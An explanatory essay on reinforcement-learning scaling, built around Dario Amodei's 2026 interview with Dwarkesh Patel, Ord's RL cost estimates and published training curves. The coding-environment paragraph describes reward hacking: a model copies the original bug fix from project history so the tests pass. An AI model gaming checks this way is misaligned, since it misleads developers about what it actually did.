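# Does scaling still hold for reinforcement learning? Dario Amodei's case to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026

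## How language models are trained, and what a scaling law is

On 13 February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. For years, public charts had shown language models improving smoothly as the computing power used to train them ("compute") grew. The labs now also spend heavily on a second kind of training, reinforcement learning (RL). Near the start of the interview, Patel asked what reason there was to expect the same smooth improvement from RL when "there's no publicly known scaling law for it".

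The "end" in the interview's title refers to AI reaching the top of the range of human ability. Amodei described models progressing from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to professional work. He calls the end point a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners that can use the same computer interfaces as people who do digital work. His hunch, which he put at about 50/50, was that this was one to three years away, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within ten years. He did not mean that progress was about to level off. Late in the conversation he told Patel that "the exponential of the underlying technology will continue as it has before".

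### Two phases of training

A language model starts out as a very large set of random numbers, called its weights. In the first phase, pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The loss would be 2.3 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth, 0.69 if it always gave it one half, and zero if it predicted every token perfectly.

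RL comes second and starts from the pre-trained weights. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The clearest public example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pre-trained model. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The RL run took about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pre-training compute in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).

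Finished products are trained in more stages. That first model mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began training the version it meant people to use by having it imitate a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. RL followed, then another round of imitation, then a second RL stage that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. "Two phases" is therefore a simplification, but RL does come second, because it works on attempts that the model itself produces and needs a model that can already produce some good ones.

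### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. Judging whether an attempt went well requires an estimate of how well it should have gone. The older standard method trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to make that estimate. GRPO instead uses the average score of the model's own attempts at the same task.

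Suppose the task is a mathematics problem and the model attempts it eight times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. A checker compares the final answers with the known solution and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Say two rollouts succeed and six fail. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, so each success lies 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the eight rewards:

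adjustment = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is 0.433, so each success gets an adjustment of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training program then changes the weights to make each token in the two successful rollouts more likely in its context, and each token in the six failed ones less likely, in proportion to these adjustments. The adjustments add to zero across the group. Rarer outcomes get larger adjustments. If seven of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have received +0.38 and the single failure −2.65. DeepSeek ran this procedure for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions per step. It also limited how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and added a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

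This feedback is imprecise because a single number covers every token of a rollout, and DeepSeek's rollouts could run to tens of thousands of tokens. A false start in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Pre-training, by contrast, compares the model's prediction with a correct answer at every token.

A group can also yield nothing at all. If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every difference from it is 0, and the weights stay where they were. The same happens if all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a neat version of this for right-or-wrong rewards: the group's standard deviation is itself the strength of the update. It peaks at 0.5 when the attempts split evenly, and it is zero when they agree. (Some variants of GRPO skip the division, which makes the adjustments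 in the example +0.75 and −0.25. Unanimous groups still contribute nothing.)

Unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, eight attempts are unanimous about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. The open training system *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. This keeps the update useful but doesn't recover the compute used for the discarded attempts.

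### What the model practises on

An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model acts, and the check that scores the result. Barber and Denain describe these environments well in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups.

Mathematics needs the simplest setup, often with no software for the model to act in. The prompt contains a problem with a definite answer, and the model writes its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. A simple rule then compares that answer with the stored solution.

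A coding environment is more complex, and typically holds a snapshot of a software project from a time when some of its tests failed. The model gets an operating system and tools for reading, changing and running the code. Its task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests to check the result. People in the industry worry about loopholes. If the project's later history is still on the disk, a model can find the original fix and copy it. The tests then pass, the reward is 1, and RL strengthens the habit of copying just as it would have strengthened debugging.

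To train models to use computers, developers build imitations of everyday programs, such as a clone of Excel. In one task, the model is given a table of raw data and must create a pivot table showing revenue by region. The grader compares the model's spreadsheet with a reference solution. One clone can host hundreds of different tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one.

The worked example shows why a task's difficulty has to suit the model. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested retiring tasks once it succeeds on about 70% of attempts. A fixed set of tasks therefore has fewer useful ones left as the model improves. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, the share of silent groups rose towards 100% as the simulated learner mastered the problems. More compute doesn't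 solve this unless someone keeps supplying harder tasks.

### Two kinds of curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a model will do from the compute, data or model size that goes into it. The classic ones for pre-training come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper that Amodei co-wrote while at OpenAI. They found that if a developer divides compute well between model size and data, the loss falls as a power law:

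loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it cuts the remaining loss by about 11%. This relationship is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, and Kaplan and colleagues reported that it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. They also noted that the line must bend before the loss reaches zero. Some loss will always remain, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

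Later scaling laws include that floor. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) models the loss as an irreducible part plus a power law in compute. It uses training runs of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters (the individual weights) to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. Pre-training laws are trusted because they can forecast a large run from smaller ones, which is a higher standard than showing that results improve with more compute.

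Companies such as OpenAI have mostly shown RL results as scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. These scores rise log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, whereas under a power law it would multiply the measured quantity by the same factor. A log-linear trend soon reaches a limit because no score can exceed 100%. For example, a model that starts at 20% and gains 15 points per tenfold increase reaches 95% after five increases, and a sixth would have to bring it to 110%.

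Real scores follow an S-shaped curve instead, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple explanation. Let *L* be the part of the loss per token that training can still remove. The model produces each correct token with probability of roughly *e*^(−*L*). If an answer needs *T* correct tokens, and their chances are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability *e*^(−*LT*). For an answer of 100 tokens, a removable loss of 0.05 gives a success rate under 1%. At 0.01 the rate is 37%, at 0.005 it is 61%, and at 0.001 it is 90%. As the loss falls steadily, the score stays near zero, then rises quickly, then slows. Tokens in a real answer are not independent, so this is only a sketch, but it reproduces the S-shape.

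Once errors are rare, halving the error rate means halving the removable loss. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 times the compute, using the exponents of Chinchilla, a later pre-training law. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% would therefore take about 90 times the compute, and going on to 97.5% would take another factor of 90. Whether that counts as diminishing returns depends on the units. Each 90-fold increase adds fewer percentage points than the last, but it still halves the error rate, and the number of halvings has no upper limit.

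The middle of an S-curve looks straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so a straight stretch on an RL chart could belong to a trend that will continue for a long way or one that is about to flatten. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to their own RL results because the success rate has a ceiling and because the S-curve gave more stable fits than a power law did.

So researchers can't compare a fall in loss directly with a rise in benchmark score, and have to fit a conversion between them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a two-step method from Meta's Llama 3, which first predicts the loss from model size and data, then fits a separate S-curve from loss to accuracy for each benchmark. The separate fits are necessary because, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports, the curve from loss to ability "varies wildly across tasks" and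 does not always run in one direction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that in machine translation, for example, the loss can keep falling while the quality scores of the translations get worse.

Benchmark scores can, however, follow scaling laws of their own. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models accuracy directly, without using the loss, and finds that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in pre-training compute, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Each benchmark's law still has to be tested by checking its predictions.

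Even then, the horizontal axes differ. The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues compares many separate models, each of the best size for its compute budget. An RL curve usually follows one model through one run, and Khatri and colleagues state that their formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. Pre-training compute and RL compute also have different effects, since RL starts from whatever pre-training has already achieved. An exponent of 0.05 on one chart therefore can't be converted into a gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute on another. When Amodei told Patel that "we're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training", the comparison of curves could support only the claim that both keep improving as compute multiplies.

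## What Amodei claimed, and the evidence he gave

Amodei's remark about RL extended a much older argument. When Patel asked him what the scaling hypothesis now amounted to, he replied that he held the same one as in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that capability comes mainly from more compute, more and broader data and a scalable objective, and that clever techniques matter little.

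### The seven factors

From memory, Amodei listed seven things that do matter:

1. Raw compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad, because a model that learns from one kind of text does poorly on others.
4. The length of training, meaning how long the training program goes on adjusting the weights.
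5. An objective function that can "scale to the moon", meaning a target that still rewards improvement when the model is already very good.
6. Normalization, which keeps the numbers passing through the network within a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which keeps the updates well proportioned, so that a step of the right size for one weight isn't wildly wrong for another.

He mentioned the last two together, as matters of numerical stability. They matter because small changes compound from layer to layer. In a network of 100 layers, a signal that grows by 10% at each layer ends up almost 14,000 times too large, and one that shrinks by 10% at each layer ends up close to zero. The factors also overlap. For example, training a model of fixed size for twice as long on fresh text doubles both the compute and the data.

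Amodei's theory already covers RL, which he treats as a second objective that can scale with more compute, alongside next-token prediction. The objective is to reach a goal, and he counts both goals with exact scores, as in mathematics and coding, and more subjective ones, as in RL from human feedback, where people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

However, Amodei pointed out a difference between the two objectives in his 2023 interview with Patel, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Any text already supplies the objective for next-token prediction. With RL "you get slowed down a bit", he said, because somebody has to design the objective. That work never ends, because the model keeps getting too good for its tasks.

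### A document few people have seen

In 2023 Amodei said that he had not made the document public and had shown it to only a few people. Unlike the 2026 version, the one he gave Patel then included the number of parameters and did not list the length of training separately. It also included "symmetries", by which he meant that a network's design has to suit the structure of its data. He named conditioning too, and said he had forgotten the seventh item.

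The date is also uncertain. In 2026 Amodei placed the document in 2017 but said that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had just come out, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in 2018. He may have been thinking of GPT-1 as work in progress, since he also told Patel that his colleague Alec Radford was "doing GPT-1" in 2017. In 2023 he had placed the document around the time of the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The discrepancy is minor, but it affects how much credit the document deserves as a prediction, because there was very little evidence about scaling language models in 2017. Amodei says the document wasn't specifically about language models, and his confidence in them came later. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, he named GPT-2, from 2019, as the model that convinced him.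 Even then, he told Patel in 2026, he put the odds at about 50/50.

The symmetries item matters more than the dates, because it leaves a role for clever inventions. Amodei's example was the LSTM, an older kind of network that cannot look back over its whole input as the transformer can. In 2023, Patel asked whether talk of scaling undersold inventions like the transformer, and suggested that Amodei saw them as removing obstacles to compute. Amodei agreed that this was roughly his view.

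Removing obstacles appears to be worth a great deal by Amodei's own estimates. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he recalled a 2020 estimate by his team that better algorithms were worth about 1.68 times as much compute each year, which compounds to a factor of about 13 over five years. He guessed that the annual multiplier had since risen to about four, apparently with better hardware included. So "cleverness doesn't matter" is defensible if it means that progress doesn't depend on any one missing idea, but it can't mean that methods contribute little.

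Amodei said that Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) makes much the same case as his. Sutton, a pioneer of RL, argued that general methods that exploit growing compute keep beating methods built on human knowledge of a subject. But Patel pointed out that Sutton is sceptical of language models. People can accept the lesson and still think the labs are scaling the wrong thing.

### The argument in five steps

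Amodei was talking, not writing a proof, but his case can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The same few factors govern how capable a system becomes, whatever its objective. *This rests on his experience in several fields, some of it public.*
2. Pre-training confirmed this, because the loss fell predictably as compute grew. *This rests on public data.*
3. RL shows the same kind of gain, with scores rising log-linearly as training continues. *This rests on public data for mathematics contests and on unpublished Anthropic results for everything else.*
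4. RL is moving from narrow tasks to broad ones, as pre-training moved from narrow collections of text to the whole internet. *The broadening is public knowledge, but the comparison is an analogy.*
5. So RL will produce general ability, as pre-training did. *This rests on the analogy, with some support from unpublished Anthropic results.*

Amodei's belief that the factors are general goes back to 2014, when he worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. He added layers, trained for longer, varied the data, and kept seeing steady improvement. Over the next three years he saw it again in robotics and in the video game Dota. In 2026 he also mentioned AlphaGo and AlphaStar, the DeepMind systems for Go and StarCraft. These are good examples of RL improving with scale, but each of the game systems mastered a single game, so they don't show whether RL can produce broad ability as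 well as extraordinary skill at one task.

Robotics also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that many people took the slow progress there as a counterexample, but he blamed a shortage of data and saw the usual patterns in the data that existed. He may well have been right, but with seven factors to choose from, a defender can nearly always find one that was missing. The hypothesis becomes testable when someone says in advance that all seven are in place.

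The evidence from pre-training is the strongest part of the case, but it is about loss. In 2023 Amodei said that the loss was "super predictable" but that specific abilities were very hard to predict. His later claims are broader. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that adding compute and training tasks brings predictable gains in "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities. In both essays he links the words "scaling laws" to the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which measured how well models predict the next token and involved no RL. That paper therefore supports the second premise but not the third.

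His account of RL has changed more than "the same hypothesis" suggests. He told Patel in the earlier interview that in 2020 he had wondered whether the best path was to do as much RL as pre-training. By 2023 he expected that RL for longer tasks would not need much additional compute. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that companies were racing to raise spending on the RL stage to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. He also wrote that the gains at that point were limited to "certain select, objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and coding competitions, and to reasoning that resembles them. He thought the field was very early on the curve, where raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

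Thirteen months later Amodei extended the claim from select tasks to "a wide variety of RL tasks". This is the most important factual claim in the interview, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it from what he said. He named no tasks beyond mathematics contests and gave no slopes, no range of compute and no forecast that a later run had confirmed. Anthropic has an ordinary reason to keep such details secret. In 2023 Amodei described restricting knowledge of each efficiency gain to the few employees who needed it, so that a departing employee or a spy could take only a little. The lack of published curves therefore doesn't count against the claim.

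Even if the unpublished results are just as Amodei describes, his conclusion wouldn't follow from them, because RL scores cover a narrower range of abilities than pre-training loss does. The loss on a broad sample of internet text is an average over history, recipes, legal argument and computer code, so a model that lowers it has usually improved at many things at once. An RL score covers only the tasks in the test. Rising scores on a hundred kinds of task would show that a model was improving at those tasks, but researchers would have to test it separately on kinds of task it wasn't trained on to see whether it was improving at those too.

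To bridge that gap, Amodei relies on the comparison with the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and on what Anthropic sees internally. "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", he told Patel. If that is right, it supports his conclusion much better than any number of log-linear curves, but it is also the least detailed part of his case. A sceptic could accept every published RL curve and still reject the fifth step, and much of Patel's questioning was about that step.

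### What he conceded

Amodei himself raised the biggest difficulty for his view, which is sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Models read trillions of tokens in pre-training, far more than a person ever hears or reads. In 2023 he estimated roughly that a person takes in some hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, a thousand to ten thousand times less than a model's training data. Yet the models were perhaps a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the brain, counting parameters against synapses. He called this "one of the remaining mysteries" and likened it to the results that nineteenth-century physicists couldn't explain.

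Three years later he still had no full explanation. He suggested that pre-training lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning, a slight change from 2023, when he said he had grown sceptical of biological analogies. Both times he guessed that the puzzle wouldn't matter in practice. His reason in 2023 was that we can measure what the models do, and their abilities keep approaching those of people. That is a reasonable answer to whether scaling will continue to work, but it is less reassuring about jobs where relevant data is scarce, and most of Patel's examples were jobs like that.

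He also admitted some doubt about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was "almost certain" of a path to those too, but said models might master every task that can be checked, apply much of that skill to the others, and still be unable to do some of them.

Amodei denied that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual ability, had already arrived and was just slow to spread through the economy. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", he said, arguing that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed. He thought coding models were speeding up programmers' work by only 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

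### The forecasts

Amodei put the odds of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He subtracted five points for events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and another five for tasks that can't be checked. Later he put the ten-year odds at "99%, 95%". The higher number is hard to reconcile with his remark that the world's unpredictability alone might cap the odds at 95%.

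His 50/50 hunch about the nearer term was looser. He first said one to two years, then immediately widened that to "maybe more like one to three", or February 2027 to February 2029 counting from the interview. In January 2025 he had written that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, so his central guess had moved somewhat later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he thought such AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer".

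Amodei was more definite about software. Because programs can be tested, he expected models to do a software engineer's whole job within one or two years. When Patel asked, he said this included setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem. Patel thought a system that could do all this would have to be an AGI already.

At the start of December 2026, none of these dates has arrived. Amodei's later essays are, if anything, more urgent. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and in November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". But the September essay gave the main cause as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which makes the year's progress hard to use as evidence for his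 February argument. If AI systems are now finding better algorithms and building better training tasks, capabilities could rise quickly even if the return on RL compute alone were flattening.

Two of Amodei's earlier forecasts can now be judged. In 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but said he had expected such a system to automate far more office work than it had. In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and complained that people had confused writing 90% of the lines with replacing 90% of the engineers. The complaint is fair, but "at least at some places" is a much weaker claim than the forecast sounded.

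### An interested witness

Anthropic makes money if Amodei is right, and it raises money on the expectation that he is. The sums grew after the interview. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported from the company's October filing for a stock-market listing that it had $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably on a wider count. According to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026), the company was aiming in mid-November for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A chief executive in that position could hardly tell an interviewer that RL was running out of steam. (Patel's side had a smaller interest of its own: one of the episode's sponsors, Labelbox, sells RL tasks and environments. He argued that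 the need for them was a bad sign anyway.)

Spending on this scale does suggest that Amodei believes what he says. Patel thought it was too little for someone who believed that geniuses in a data center were one to three years off, and asked why he wasn't buying every chip available. Amodei answered that he was surer of the technology than of how soon customers would pay for it. He said a company that bought $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 would go bankrupt if its revenue came a year late. That is a sound business reason to buy less, so Anthropic's purchases are a poor measure of his technical confidence in either direction.

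Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the February interview point by point and took Amodei's side on most of the technical questions. He thinks Amodei is mostly right about generalization. In his view, developers need checkable tasks to train on, but the resulting skills often work on other tasks, if less well. He adds that more work is checkable than it first appears, because people may be able to score the parts of a task that they can't score as a whole. Patel asked why labs bother with RL environments, and Mowshowitz answers that they plainly work, while learning on the fly so far doesn't.

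He is more critical of the forecasts. He calls the 90%-of-code prediction clearly wrong, though less wrong than the predictions of people who expected little to happen, and attributes the error largely to Amodei overestimating how fast programmers would adopt the tools. He also finds Amodei overconfident about the country of geniuses arriving by 2028, and more confident in conversation than in his business decisions. But he thinks the 15–20% speed-up figure is too low, and notes that giving such a small figure was against Amodei's interest.

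## What the published training curves show, and what the gains cost

The public evidence for RL scaling that Amodei gave Patel came from other companies, some of which had reported that a model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, is log-linear in training time. He didn't name the companies, but the best-known curves of this kind come from OpenAI. A well-known argument that RL scales badly is also based on these curves.

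### Two charts with missing numbers

OpenAI published the first chart in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first "reasoning model", which it had trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The chart has two panels, both with the AIME score on the vertical axis. In the left panel, the score rises with the compute OpenAI used for RL. In the right panel, it rises with inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer questions and which depends mainly on how many tokens it writes per question. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and at first neither had any numbers. A later version has relative labels, which show that each panel covers a factor of about 100 in compute, but not the absolute amounts. Lambert (2026) still included the chart on the second slide of *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a lecture at Cornell University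 that November.

The second chart appeared in OpenAI's launch video for o3, in April 2025. It uses another version of AIME and plots o1's scores as compute grows a thousandfold, then o3's over a further tenfold increase. The presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) argues that it most likely shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be surprising if the axis showed total training compute.

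Both charts fit Amodei's description, "log-linear", but they cover one contest and one company. The first chart spans a factor of 100 and the second a factor of 10,000, while the pre-training scaling law of 2020 spanned a factor of 100 million.

### From slopes to exchange rates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, used the two charts to estimate how much RL compute improves performance. He published the analysis as an essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, in October 2025, and as a paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, in November. The table gives his readings of the charts and the slopes calculated from them.

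| Chart | What increased | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold | Increase needed for 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | RL compute | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| o1 | Inference compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| o3 | RL compute | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

In the o1 chart, the RL line is a little over half as steep as the inference line. Ord rounds this to half, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, so it would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The straight-line estimates in the last column are somewhat lower. If the lines are the middle sections of S-curves, the RL multiples are about 11,000 for the o1 chart and 4,500 for the o3 chart. So 10,000 is on the high side, but it is the right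 order of magnitude.

Under the same rule, ten times more RL compute is equivalent to about three times more inference compute, since three is roughly the square root of ten. Ord checked this against OpenAI's charts of score against tokens used. o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's training chart shows that o3 had ten times the RL compute, which supports the rule. He also found that GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of graduate-level science questions. This is weaker support because he had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and could say only that another tenfold increase would fit the rule.

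Then comes the number that made the essay famous. Each early GPT generation used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. How much RL would produce a jump of that size? OpenAI's charts can't answer this, so Ord borrowed two estimates of how training trades against inference, one by Andy Jones (2021) and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI (2023). Both equate 100 times more training compute with roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. The conversion then runs:

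100 × pre-training ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × RL

The last step squares the thousand, because RL needs twice as many factors of ten.

Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is much less certain than the 10,000. Both borrowed estimates predate reasoning models, and Jones studied board games. Any errors are also in the exponents, so even small ones change the result a lot. Using the slope ratio measured from the o1 chart, 1.8 instead of 2, cuts the million to about 285,000. If 100 times more training were worth only 100 times more inference, the result would be 10,000.

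His explanation doesn't fully account for the shallow slope either. He attributes it to RL supplying less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction. But a constant disadvantage, however large, only shifts a line sideways on a logarithmic chart. To flatten the line, the disadvantage has to grow during training. This could happen if rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, each step uses more compute than the last, so 100 times the compute covers only ten times the steps, and the slope halves. In that case, developers could recover some of the slope by keeping rollouts short.

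### What another tenfold costs

A tenfold increase in RL compute can barely change total training compute or multiply it several times over, depending on how much of the total RL already uses. The next table extends Ord's example, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| RL compute before | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
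| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

On a log-linear trend, each row adds the same number of points. At the o3 chart's slope, the first 15.5-point gain requires a 9% increase in training compute, and the third requires a 450% increase.

Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 may have looked like the first row. If so, it was a bargain, because OpenAI paid slightly more for training once and avoided tripling the tokens in every answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also attributes o1's jump in performance to a new method rather than to much more training compute.

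By July 2025 at least one company seemed to have reached the third row. In its launch video for Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which RL compute was about as large as pre-training compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that a second millionfold was out of reach. For Grok 4 it would take a million data centres the size of xAI's and five years of the world's electricity. (Strictly it would take half that, by the same sum that gives 5.5 and not 10. It hardly matters.)

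The October version put the end of cheap RL scaling at "a further 10x". In November Ord changed this to "a further 10x or 100x", and the higher figure doubles the remaining gain under his own rule. He also changed his closing warning from saying that AI companies "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to saying that they "may be losing" it.

Epoch AI had already predicted a slowdown with a simpler argument that needs no exchange rates. RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only while it was small. Once it was as large as the biggest training runs, it could grow no faster than they did, about fourfold a year. At the o3 chart's slope, a year of fourfold growth would add about 9 points, whereas the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 added 15.5 points in four months.

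### The prestige charge

Two months before he interviewed Amodei, Patel published *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, in which one heading reads "RL scaling is laundering the prestige of pretraining scaling". He wrote that pre-training had shown a clean and general trend across many orders of magnitude, almost as predictable as a law of physics. He argued that people were now using that record to justify optimism about RL on checkable tasks, which had no well-fitted public trend. When researchers pieced one together from scarce public data, he wrote, the results were "quite bearish", and he cited Ord's figure of a million as an example.

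He was right about the prestige. Nobody outside OpenAI can forecast a larger run from a chart that has no units, so when Amodei told him in February that RL showed "the same scaling", he was drawing on pre-training's reputation without a published law of the same kind behind him. But the bearish number has the same defect. It comes from two charts, two borrowed estimates and a chain of exponents, so it is no better fitted than the optimism it was meant to deflate. (Khatri and colleagues had in fact already fitted curves to their own RL runs by then, though on much smaller budgets than the leading labs have.)

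### Testing the pessimistic case

AIME scores can't show whether more RL will keep improving models, because o3 already scores 88%. At the same slope, another tenfold increase in RL compute would bring the score to 103.5%, so the curve has to flatten even if further RL would help a great deal on harder problems.

Newer figures from Anthropic avoid this ceiling. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which stresses that pre-training loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. This makes it possible to compare models that had almost the same pre-training loss and different training afterwards. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored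 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, an index that Anthropic builds from many capability tests. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart with nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved through pre-training, is only 10 points above GPT-4o. The tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 came with a gain of 6.5 points, about two-thirds of GPT-4.5's gain. RL looks better here than in Ord's millionfold estimate, which he summed up as "breathtakingly inefficient". But the comparison doesn't cleanly refute him, because a proper exchange rate would also need the pre-training compute of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the test settings differed between models.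 Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, while Ord would attribute most of it to the longer reasoning that RL made possible.

RL and inference are not really alternatives. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, which doesn't reason at length, with the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic probably built from it. With the same number of tokens, 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of the improvement came from letting it write about 30 times more, and its RL was what made the extra tokens useful. A developer probably couldn't skip the RL and give the untrained model 100 times more tokens instead, though an exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 seems to imply this. A model that hasn't learned to reason at length soon stops gaining from extra tokens. More RL can raise the level at which the inference curve flattens, which a comparison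 of slopes leaves out.

Ord accepts that RL lets language models reason for longer, and says this may be its most important legacy for them. But he worries about the cost of running them, because training is a one-off cost, while a model that needs 30 times the tokens costs 30 times as much on every question. His own comparisons, however, show that RL can also reduce that cost, since o3 needs a third of o1's tokens for the same score. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes an RL method that trains a coding model at every level of reasoning effort in one run. On Cognition's own coding benchmark, the model came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost.

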